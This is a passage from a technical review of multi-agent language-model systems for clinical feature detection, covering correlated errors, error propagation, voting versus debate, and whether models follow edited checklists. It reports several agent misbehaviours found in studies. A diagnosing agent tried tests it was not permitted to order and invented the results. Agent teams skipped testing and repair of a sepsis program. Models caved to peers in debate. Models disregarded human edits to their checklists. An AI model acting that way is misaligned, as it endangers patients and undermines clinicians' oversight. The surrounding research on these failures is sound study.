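In the last column, every figure equals the error rate of a single agent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove more generally that as the correlation approaches 1, every committee rule of the form "at least k of n" behaves like one member. Correlation reduces false alarms under "any one present" but also removes the protection that a second true flag gives. Under five-of-nine it moves errors from borderline patients to clear ones. A clinician might accept a wrong label for a patient with five symptoms, but a 10% chance of missing someone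 with all nine would be alarming.

In real systems, misses are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. If two flags each miss 20% of cases and their misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.3, the chance that at least one flag detects a case is 91%, down from 96% when the misses are independent.

Agents can make correlated errors without communicating, because some cases are harder than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that independent samples from one model will fail together on cases that are hard for that model. A terse note could make all seven red-flag agents fail together in this way. In the paper's tests on rough numerical estimates, errors that a model repeated from sample to sample made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging more samples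 barely helped.

Most measurements of correlation concern several models that answer the same question, as when a designer takes three votes on each red flag. The factor 1 + (n − 1)r from the PHQ sum applies here too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses it to show that adding voters can't make a majority steadily more reliable while the correlation persists. Dividing the number of voters by this factor gives the effective number of independent ones:

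$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each. By the formula, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were no more correlated within a prompt style than across styles, so varying the wording of a question is unlikely to make the answers independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

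Repeated votes from a single model add even less. Li and Hai sampled each model three times and found a median correlation of 1.00 between its own answers, on a scale that estimates the agreement underlying yes/no votes. Models from different families had correlations of about 0.6 on the same scale. Taking the majority of a single model's three answers reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001. Debate doesn't restore independence either. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to barely more than one voter after twelve rounds.

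### Confident errors and a shared base model

If a hospital adds a second model to catch the first one's worst errors, the second may repeat them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which a model called Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of graded texts, and looked at the verdicts of three language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, even though Jev, unlike those models, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

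Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if all the models grade too severely. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label, and from this predicted a repetition rate of 50.3%. With a second model of Jev's type, the observed rate was 86.5% and the predicted rate was 47.9%. Replacing the three language models with more expensive versions from the same companies made little difference to the observed rate for Jev, which was 94.8%.

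The sample was deliberately extreme, and the excess above chance was smaller over all of Jev's errors, between 8.6 and 34.2 percentage points depending on the test set. Some of the confident "errors" may also be defensible, because of the 72 from sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where those raters disagreed.

The language models in this test came from three different companies. Agents that share one base model should be even less likely to disagree about the same question, although Rao and Callison-Burch did not test that case. If the meningismus agent misreads a note with high confidence, a second call to the same model will probably repeat the mistake. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a doctor would also be risky, because other models tend to repeat the confident errors.

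The result is weaker evidence about agents that judge different features. A model that doesn't recognise "nuchal rigidity" as a stiff neck will get meningismus wrong, but that doesn't make it more likely to get papilloedema wrong. Errors spread across features when they have a common source, such as a tendency to answer "yes" when unsure, or the words "known migraine" at the top of the note. The closest available measurement is the correlation of 0.16 that remained in Sunkavalli's separate calls, which suggests that common sources have a real but moderate effect. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for clinical feature agents.

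### Predicting how an error spreads

The formulas above apply when code combines the verdicts. When agents read one another's messages, the effect of a mistake depends on whether the next agent adopts, ignores or corrects it. Two models from late 2026 are meant to estimate this effect from recorded runs.

The first is REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents, which Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed. They run the same question through a system twice, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. Another language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. REPA then fits two tables of numbers, or matrices, for each agent v:

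$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here f contains the planted error and the changes in the messages that reach the agent, A describes how these change its input, and M describes how much of that change appears in its output. Multiplying the matrices along each path and adding the products predicts the change in the final answer. For example, with one kind of error and two agents in a row, if the first passes on 80% of a change and the second passes on 50% of what it receives, the model predicts that 40% of the original change will reach the final answer.

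The tests used three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. On new questions, REPA's ranking of the conditions by how far errors spread had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. REPA predicted the size of the changes only slightly better than the regression, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test on ten subjects, it ranked conditions well for both DNA and photosynthesis, but its average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. The scores REPA predicts come from a language model that was told the type of planted error and instructed to disregard it.

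REPA could help a developer decide which agent to repair first. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function in an experiment, REPA identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent whose output had changed most. But REPA is a poor fit for threshold rules because its equations are linear, so halving an error halves its effect. Under a rule that requires five of nine symptoms, missing one symptom reverses the diagnosis of a patient who has five but doesn't affect that of a patient who has seven.

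In the same experiments, planting an error in the input shared by every agent lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while planting it in one agent's input lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A false "known migraine" in a patient's note is a shared error, because all seven feature agents read the note. An error confined to one feature agent could do more harm than the 2 to 4 points suggest, because no other agent rechecks a feature such as meningismus. In the experiments, the other agents were working on the same question and could make up for the mistake.

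The second model, IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation), estimates the probability that each agent in a finished run is wrong. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start with a score b for the receiving agent, based on a sign of uncertainty such as its stated confidence. A small neural network then reads a numerical summary of the exchange between sender and receiver, and produces two adjustments, δ₀ for a correct sender and δ₁ for a wrong one. IE-Prop weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, r:

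$$\text{risk} = \sigma\bigl(b + (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With several senders, IE-Prop adds up their adjustments. For an example with one sender, suppose b = −1, which alone implies a risk of 27%, with δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 1.5. The receiver's risk is then 25% if the sender's is 20%, and 52% if the sender's is 80%. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, assumes that a riskier sender can never make the receiver safer. IE-Prop allows δ₁ to be negative, which covers a receiver that notices and corrects the sender's mistake.

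Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) in three arrangements of four agents. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). In 46 of 54 comparisons on school mathematics and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, IE-Prop had a higher AUROC than a version that read only the final agent's text. The average gain was about 0.05.

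The medical results are weaker than that average suggests. On MedQA, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.53 with the smallest model, no better than guessing, and 0.69 to 0.79 with the largest. PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training, did better than IE-Prop in five of the nine MedQA comparisons with the largest model. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on the other two subjects and tested it on MedQA, its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.62, so a hospital would probably need labelled runs of its own.

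IE-Prop needs the receiver's output to estimate a risk, so it can flag a finished answer for review but can't stop an error before it reaches the receiver. Tracking risk across several steps raised the AUROC by 0.024 when the agents worked in a chain. Feature agents that report directly to a final model don't form a chain. If code combines their verdicts, a learned estimate of the last step is unnecessary, because the code can flip each verdict in turn and show exactly which ones would change the label.

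### Strong components in a weak system

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when designers choose each agent for its individual performance. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis. The agents split the work by stage rather than by feature: one ordered examinations and tests, a second labelled laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis.

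The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, then used half of the rest to choose the agents and the other half, 1,190 patients, to test the systems. Each of eight models first did all three tasks alone. GPT-4o scored best on ordering tests, GPT-4.1 on interpreting them and Gemini 2.0 Flash on diagnosis, so these three formed the "Best of Breed" system.

| System | Correct diagnoses on 1,190 test patients |
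|---|---|
| Best of Breed | 67.7% |
| Best single model | 75.6% |
| Best multi-agent system | 77.4% |

The best multi-agent system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for diagnosis. Comparing Best of Breed with the winner among 25 other multi-agent systems exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the winner probably had some luck on the test patients. But Best of Breed beat only 2 of those 25 systems and 1 of the 8 single models, so it did poorly even without that comparison.

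In the Best of Breed system, the first agent stopped before it had essential information, often a scan for pancreatitis, in 7.1% of cases, compared with 1.9% in the best system. The diagnosing agent was not allowed to order tests, but it tried to in 13.9% of cases and then invented the results. The best system invented results in 0.4% of cases. Of the 174 patients whom only the best system diagnosed correctly, the Best of Breed system invented results for 81 and gathered too little information for another 63.

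Bedi and colleagues attribute this to poor compatibility between models that communicate differently. Systems built from three different models did have a lower median accuracy than the others, but there were only six of them, including Best of Breed itself, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The way they chose the components offers a simpler explanation. They picked the first agent because it covered many recommended types of test with few orders. That measure favours stopping early and had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy across the systems (−0.06). They picked Gemini because it diagnosed accurately when it had ordered its own tests. That score didn't measure how it would behave when another agent had stopped testing too soon and it couldn't order more tests.

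## How definitions and disagreements between agents change the result

The calculations so far treat every feature verdict as right or wrong, which requires each feature to have a clear boundary. Many clinical features overlap, so if each has its own agent, two agents may both count the same passage as an example of their feature, or neither may.

### Persecution and reference

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a persecutory delusion as a belief that others are plotting against, watching or trying to harm the person. A delusion of reference is a belief that neutral events, objects or people carry special messages for that person.

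Suppose a patient says, "The newsreader touches her collar to let me know they're watching my house." The gesture is a private message and its content is surveillance, so a persecution agent and a reference agent should both answer "yes". Another patient says, "People laugh when I walk past, and I know it's about me." Nobody in this account sends a message or plans any harm, so both agents may answer "no". Exclusion rules can make such omissions more likely. If the reference agent's instructions leave hostile behaviour to the persecution agent, and the persecution agent's instructions require a threat, neither agent records the belief. A single call containing both definitions at least lets the model compare them.

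In *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people*, 127 of 200 patients believed that others were talking about them, and almost half of those also reported negative reactions from others. Clinical instruments differ in how they separate ideas of reference from persecutory ideas. The SIPS, an interview for people at high risk of psychosis, puts paranoid ideas of reference under persecutory ideas, according to *The heterogeneity of attenuated and brief limited psychotic symptoms*. The R-GPTS questionnaire, described in *Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs based on aetiological models*, scores the two on separate scales. A designer who takes one definition from each instrument could create an overlap or a gap between the agents' categories without noticing.

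The harm from overlaps and gaps between the agents depends on how the system combines their labels. If it only records whether any delusion is present, it does no harm for both agents to label the same passage, but a passage that neither labels may be the only evidence in the transcript. If the system counts delusions to measure severity, labeling a passage twice inflates the count. Chen and colleagues' guideline allows both labels on one passage, which avoids forcing a choice between them but works poorly for counting. Both agents need to use the same rule, whichever one the designer chooses.

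### Fuller definitions in the audio-diary study

Wu and colleagues' headache agents did badly when given questions without added detail. Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of detail help, using spoken diaries that 231 people in the United States with at least moderate persecutory ideas had recorded on their phones for 30 days. They took each person's first entry of more than 30 seconds and kept those longer than three sentences. This left 136 transcripts, of which they used 14 to develop the prompts and 122 for the evaluation.

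Three open models, GLM-4.6, GPT-OSS and Qwen-3, each labelled every transcript for type of delusion, emotional response and behavioural response. Each model received all 31 categories, so these "agents" are much closer to an itemised single call than to feature agents. The study tests definitions and ways of settling disagreements, not the use of one agent per feature.

Each of the four prompt levels kept the previous level's text and added to it:

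| Prompt level | Delusion type, precision: GLM-4.6 | GPT-OSS | Qwen-3 | Emotional response, F1: GLM-4.6 | GPT-OSS | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category names | 0.586 | 0.525 | 0.598 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| 2. Plus definitions | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.598 | 0.767 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| 3. Plus exclusion rules and key tests | 0.567 | 0.612 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.803 | 0.750 |
| 4. Plus examples | 0.726 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.768 |

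Precision on delusion type was between 0.52 and 0.60 with the shortest prompt and between 0.67 and 0.75 with the fullest. Recall changed by no more than 0.06, so the models dropped many false labels and few true ones. Definitions alone did little for any of the three models. Chen and colleagues emphasise the exclusion rules, which fits Qwen-3, as it improved most at level 3, but GLM-4.6 improved only when it was given the examples.

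The headache study's single models, which had at most 30 billion parameters, did worse with seven definitions in the prompt. The models here have at least 120 billion parameters and made good use of a much longer guideline. Splitting a task because its definitions are too long for one prompt may therefore be justified mainly for small models.

The fullest prompt lowered F1 on emotional response with all three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict rules handle emotions poorly because speakers usually imply them, and that the emotion guidelines were less developed than those for delusions. F1 on behavioural response rose from between 0.46 and 0.51 to between 0.58 and 0.62, but with the full prompt the models found help-seeking in 13 to 20 transcripts, while the experts found it in one. The definition may be part of the reason, because it covers reaching out to friends, family or clinicians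 for support without saying that the support must concern the delusion.

An overall score hides faults like this. The experts gave 73 delusion labels to 63 test transcripts, and 58 of the labels were "persecutory". A program that detected delusions perfectly and called each one persecutory would have an F1 of 0.853 for type, higher than any system in the study. Only four transcripts had the label "reference", too few to show how well models separate it from persecution.

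Iannotta, Ceparano and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Thought and Language Disorder Scale in schizophrenia*, found a similar spread in agreement between items. A model scored 30 signs of disordered thought and speech in 33 patients, and its totals agreed well with clinicians' totals (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). On single items, kappa ranged from 0.94 for blocked thinking to 0.25 for excessive talking. The confidence interval for excessive talking runs from below zero to 0.67, so judging a feature agent for a sign like this requires many more patients.

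Developers can use disagreements to find the definitions that need rewriting. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did this for conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. They labelled samples by hand, compared their labels with a model's and rewrote the codebook where the two differed. After three rounds, they had reduced 53 codes to 28, and the model's agreement with them (a kappa of 0.566) was close to their agreement with one another (0.613).

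### What the experts' labels can show

In the diary study, two licensed clinical psychologists labelled the transcripts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The psychologists initially agreed 61.8% of the time on whether a transcript contained a delusion. When both found one, they agreed on the emotional response 63.3% of the time and on the behavioural response 60.0% of the time.

The published figures imply that both psychologists found a delusion in 60 of the 136 transcripts, neither did in 24, and they disagreed on 52. Kappa is therefore between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on how the "yes" answers in the disputed cases were divided between them. The final labels on the test transcripts are 63 "delusion" and 59 "no delusion". If the adjudicator changed only disputed labels, at least 35 of the 52 disputes must have ended in "no delusion". A model that answers "yes" on one of those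 transcripts is scored as giving a false positive, even though one licensed psychologist gave the same answer.

The adjudicator applied the written guideline, and the fuller prompts contained text from the same guideline. The gain in precision is therefore good evidence that models can follow a written boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary is clinically right.

The labels also limit how high a meaningful score can go. In every dispute about presence, one psychologist's first answer matched the final label and the other's did not, so on average their first answers matched the final label 81% of the time. Judging by their scores and label counts, the models matched the final label on 84% to 85% of the test transcripts. At that level, a further gain may only mean that a model has come closer to one adjudicator's habits.

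A simple calculation shows what noisy labels do to a comparison. Suppose a feature agent is truly right in a share *a* of cases, the reference label is wrong in a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent. For a yes/no feature, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 15% of the labels are wrong, an agent with a true accuracy of 90% scores 78%, one with 95% scores 81.5%, and a perfect agent scores 85%. Given enough cases, the 95% agent still ranks above the 90% agent, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. If one agent tends to make the same mistakes as the experts, even the ranking can be wrong.

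A raw agreement rate can make a reference standard look worse than it is, because it counts differences that don't matter clinically. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about patients with a blood cancer and agreed directly on 65.2%. Of the cases that went to adjudication, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% involved a clinically insignificant difference, and only 8.4% were clinically significant disagreements.

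Adjudication doesn't necessarily produce the truth either. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text from chatbots, found low agreement among the adjudicators and suggests treating their judgements as one more perspective. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists label 50 cancer cases independently and kept their disagreements as data. The diary study could have done something similar by scoring the models separately on the 84 transcripts where the psychologists agreed about presence and the 52 where they didn't. An error on an agreed transcript is clearly the model's fault, whereas an apparent error on a disputed one may just match the other psychologist's judgement.

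### Voting, judging and debating

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of settling disagreements between models. One was a majority vote among all three. With a judge, Qwen-3 read the labels and reasoning of GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS and decided between them. In the debate, those two models first defended or revised their answers for up to two turns, and Qwen-3 then ruled. The judge and the debate came into play only on the 31 transcripts where the two models disagreed. The F1 scores on all 122 transcripts, with the full prompt, were:

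| Target | Best single model | Majority vote | Judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a delusion | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Type of delusion | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.765 |
| Emotional response | 0.768 | 0.800 | 0.738 | 0.719 |
| Behavioural response | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0.584 | 0.634 |

Voting barely differed from the best single model on delusions, though a developer doesn't know in advance which model will be best. Voting helped more with emotions and behaviour. The overall scores understate the damage from debate because most transcripts were not debated. On the 31 disputed transcripts, debate had an F1 of 0.545 for type, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for each model alone.

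In one transcript, the speaker felt that people were researching them online to find things to use against them, but also called such thoughts irrational. The experts and GPT-OSS both labelled this persecutory. GLM-4.6 argued that it was not a delusion, because someone who doubts a belief doesn't hold it with fixed conviction. GPT-OSS abandoned its correct label within one turn, and the judge confirmed the mistake.

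Chen and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. The definitions probably contributed too. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion requires a fixed belief, as *I was trying to save the world* notes, while the study's definition of "persecutory" requires only a belief that others intend harm. GLM-4.6 had found a real gap in the guideline, and a rule on how much doubt is compatible with a delusion would have settled the case without a debate.

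The comparison also favours voting in one respect. The vote included Qwen-3's independent reading of the transcript, whereas in the debate Qwen-3 decided only after reading the other models' arguments. Part of the difference may therefore come from losing that independent reading.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer the agent reads from a peer adds one unit to the matching weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, a belief of 60%, and reads the answer of a peer who is also right 60% of the time. The agent's expected belief afterwards is

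$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

Debate between agents makes an agent more or less confident in a given case but no more accurate on average. It can help only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In tests on seven benchmarks with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. On the medical questions alone, debate was slightly more accurate than voting with that model (80.5% to 81.6%, against 79.4%) but less accurate with Llama 3.1.

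Discussion also makes agreement less informative. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer medical exam questions separately, read a joint summary of their analyses and answer again. On the US exam questions, an agent that alone had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. An agent that alone had a wrong answer switched only slightly more often, in 68% to 78% of cases.

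As a result, the reliability of a unanimous answer after the discussion depended on whether the agents had agreed from the start. On the same questions, unanimous answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if they had, and 58% to 63% of the time if the first vote had been two to one. Across the study's two question sets, one American and one Vietnamese, agreement in the first vote had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69 for detecting wrong final answers, compared with 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance, for agreement in the second vote.

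A system should therefore store every agent's verdict before any agent reads another's. If the agents then discuss the case, the reviewer can still see that the first vote was split. Feature agents don't normally vote, because each judges a different feature, but this rule applies whenever a designer runs several models on one red flag or asks two agents to settle a disputed passage. Even votes cast separately are weaker evidence if the models make correlated errors.

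Plain voting can also go wrong, because the minority may have found the decisive evidence. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a patient with a red, swollen breast. Two of three specialist agents rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the notes showed no fever or abscess. The third accepted it because of the redness and swelling. An "attending physician" model read all three arguments and correctly sided with the minority. In tests on hospital records, the complete system's F1 was 1.7 to 8.2 points higher than that of majority voting with each of the three language models used in the comparison. The judge in the diary study brought no such gain, so whether a judge helps seems to depend on the task and the rest of the system.

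### When the answer is "cannot tell"

The specialists in Lu and colleagues' system could vote to keep a diagnosis, refuse it or stay neutral. An addiction specialist might stay neutral on a narrowed neck artery because it has no basis for an opinion. If the specialists with an opinion agreed and outnumbered the neutral ones, their view stood. If at least half the votes were neutral, the attending model's initial judgement stood. If specialists contradicted one another, the attending model decided. The comparisons cover whole systems, so they don't show how much the neutral vote contributed.

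For a feature agent, the third value covers findings missing from the note, such as the headache patient's eye examination, and the aggregation rule has to handle it. Under "any one present", the system should return "not urgent" only if every verdict is "no", with none unknown. Under the five-of-nine rule, code can count the unknown symptoms first as absent and then as present. A patient with three symptoms present and one unknown can't reach five, so the unknown symptom can't change the result. With four present and one unknown, the diagnosis depends on the unknown symptom, and the system can show the doctor which question to ask.

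An agent might be unable to reach a verdict because the transcript lacks the relevant passage, or because the definition doesn't settle how to classify a passage that is there, such as "People laugh when I walk past". If the agent records both situations as "cannot tell", a developer can't distinguish them. A short reason code next to the verdict would be enough to separate them.

### Problems that belong to no agent

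Another risk is that each agent does its own job and none deals with what falls between them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder.

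The teams' programs missed more patients than those written by single agents. Sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, but only 5 points and 1 point lower with two other Claude models. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to act when others are present.

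Across all five models, single agents' programs had a sensitivity 24 points higher than the teams'. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. They only observed these behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference.

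The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any module. This raised sensitivity by 32 points over the ordinary team. A lead without the document added 26 points, though less consistently across models, and the document alone added 15. Reviews by other agents didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either.

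Feature agents judge notes rather than write software, so these results apply to them only by analogy. But splitting the classification by feature creates the same kind of gap. For example, all seven agents read about the 52-year-old woman's fall downstairs, and each follows its instructions correctly by ignoring it. Telling all seven to report anything worrying would resemble the shared responsibility that failed in the sepsis teams.

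A better design would give the job to one additional agent. After the seven verdicts are recorded, this agent would receive the note, the verdicts and all seven definitions. It would report findings outside the list, passages that two agents had claimed and passages that fell just outside two definitions. Its report would go to the doctor separately and would not change the label. A developer can test this design by adding a fall, a pregnancy or another unlisted warning sign to old notes and counting how often the report mentions it.

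## Whether intermediate outputs help people find mistakes

Supporters of feature agents and of itemised single calls both argue that a doctor can find a mistake more easily in a list of verdicts than behind a bare label. That argument combines four separate claims:

- The doctor can see the feature verdicts.
- The verdicts determine the label.
- The doctor can check each verdict against the patient's record.
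- Correcting a wrong verdict corrects the label.

Suppose the seven red-flag agents have judged the 52-year-old woman's note, and another model reads the note and the verdicts and writes a final summary. The screen shows three "yes" verdicts and the label "urgent", so the doctor will probably assume that the label came from the verdicts. But the model may have based it on the fever and the word "sudden" in the note, and might have written "urgent" whatever the agents had answered, and the doctor couldn't tell this from the screen.

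The difference appears when the doctor corrects the verdicts. Suppose the doctor learns that the headache built up over two days, finds that the neck isn't stiff and discovers that the temperature belonged to another patient. The doctor changes all three verdicts to "no" and reruns the last step. The model's prompt still contains the original note, which lists a sudden headache, a stiff neck and a temperature of 38.9 °C, so the model may write "urgent" again. Fixed code receives only the seven verdicts, so it returns "not urgent". Deterministic aggregation therefore guarantees that the verdicts determine the label, so correcting them also corrects the label, but it doesn't make the verdicts easier to check.

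### Whether models follow their own checklists

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic had a model break a question into subquestions, answer each in a separate context and then combine the answers. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and measured how often the final answer changed. It changed more often with separate contexts than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the answer depended more on the written steps, but accuracy was somewhat lower. The result supports using separate calls, although a model still wrote the final answer.

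In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a correction changes the answer. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer, so each edit has exactly one correct new answer. In the task closest to a list of red flags, a model marks six to eight points about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, then gives a weighted total. The researchers changed some of the marks, returned the edited list with the student's answer, and asked for the total again. The table shows averages across twelve open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

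| Task | Answer follows from the model's own structure | Answer also follows after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 23% |

Using larger models did not reliably help. Qwen-3 32B fell from 85% to 75% on chemistry, but from 85% to 50% on factual claims. Models judged 82% of those claims correctly without a checklist, and Somov and colleagues suggest that the models could reach the verdict directly from the claim. A model could likewise classify a headache note directly from its text.

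Models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct structure than when it fixed an incorrect one. This is discouraging for oversight because a doctor's edits are meant to correct mistakes.

The standard prompt did not mention that anyone might have edited the checklist, so it was not unreasonable for a model to favour the student's answer over a checklist that contradicted it. Clearer instructions had mixed effects. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the checklist as the most authoritative evidence raised its score after edits from 52% to 63% on chemistry, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the model to follow edits raised the chemistry score to 73% and left the factual-claims score at 29%.

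When the model only had to pass its checklist to a tool that did the last step, the drop after an edit was much smaller, below 3 points in most tests. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on chemistry, apparently because they struggled to write out the list for the tool. A clinical system can avoid this if its code reads the stored verdicts directly. None of the four tasks was clinical. The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the leading models of late 2026 may follow edits more reliably.

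An agent can also depart from a good plan. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude write and then carry out statistical plans for a study of eye disease. One of the two best plans excluded the number of injections from a formula, but the agent's code included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329 instead of 1.434. A reviewer who approved the plan without reading the code would have missed the error.

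Medical systems in which a model combines several opinions have related faults. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated auditor on 14,400 cases across six multi-agent designs. In 28.8% of cases the auditor judged that an agent's assigned authority had distorted the final answer, and in 5.1% it judged that an incorrect consensus had suppressed a correct minority view. These rates are uncertain, because medical experts confirmed about three-quarters of the auditor's positive findings in a validation sample. But a doctor who read every opinion in such a case could still misunderstand why the system gave its answer.

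### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A design from image recognition forces the label to depend on named features. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one network to predict features, which they call concepts, and another to predict the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here x is the input, ĉ the list of predicted concepts and ŷ the label. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label was the severity of osteoarthritis. Because f computes the label from ĉ alone, a person can replace a wrong value and obtain a new label. Supplying the correct values of a few concepts reduced the error in the predicted severity.

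Feature agents followed by fixed code have the same structure. The agents together correspond to g and the aggregation rule to f, except that clinicians wrote the rule instead of a network learning it.

The main weakness of the trained version is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the input that the concept's name doesn't cover. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues described the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). It arises easily when the first network passes on probabilities. For example, a system might rate meningismus at 0.62 if the patient also has a fever and at 0.58 if not, and the second network can learn to treat that small difference as a sign of infection. A doctor who sees "meningismus, 62%" can't tell that the number also encodes the fever. If the doctor finds a stiff neck and changes the value to 100%,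 this would erase the hidden information and could make the label worse.

Yes/no verdicts allow much less leakage of this kind, and designers don't usually train feature agents to improve the final label, but a milder form can still occur. In the headache study, one meningismus agent inferred the sign from spinal fluid results that pointed to meningitis. A doctor who then found a supple neck would correctly change the verdict to "no", which would remove the only trace of the meningitis from the code's input. Leakage is also likely if the system sends each agent's written rationale to a summarising model, since a rationale about the neck can mention anything in the note.

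### How studies score interpretability

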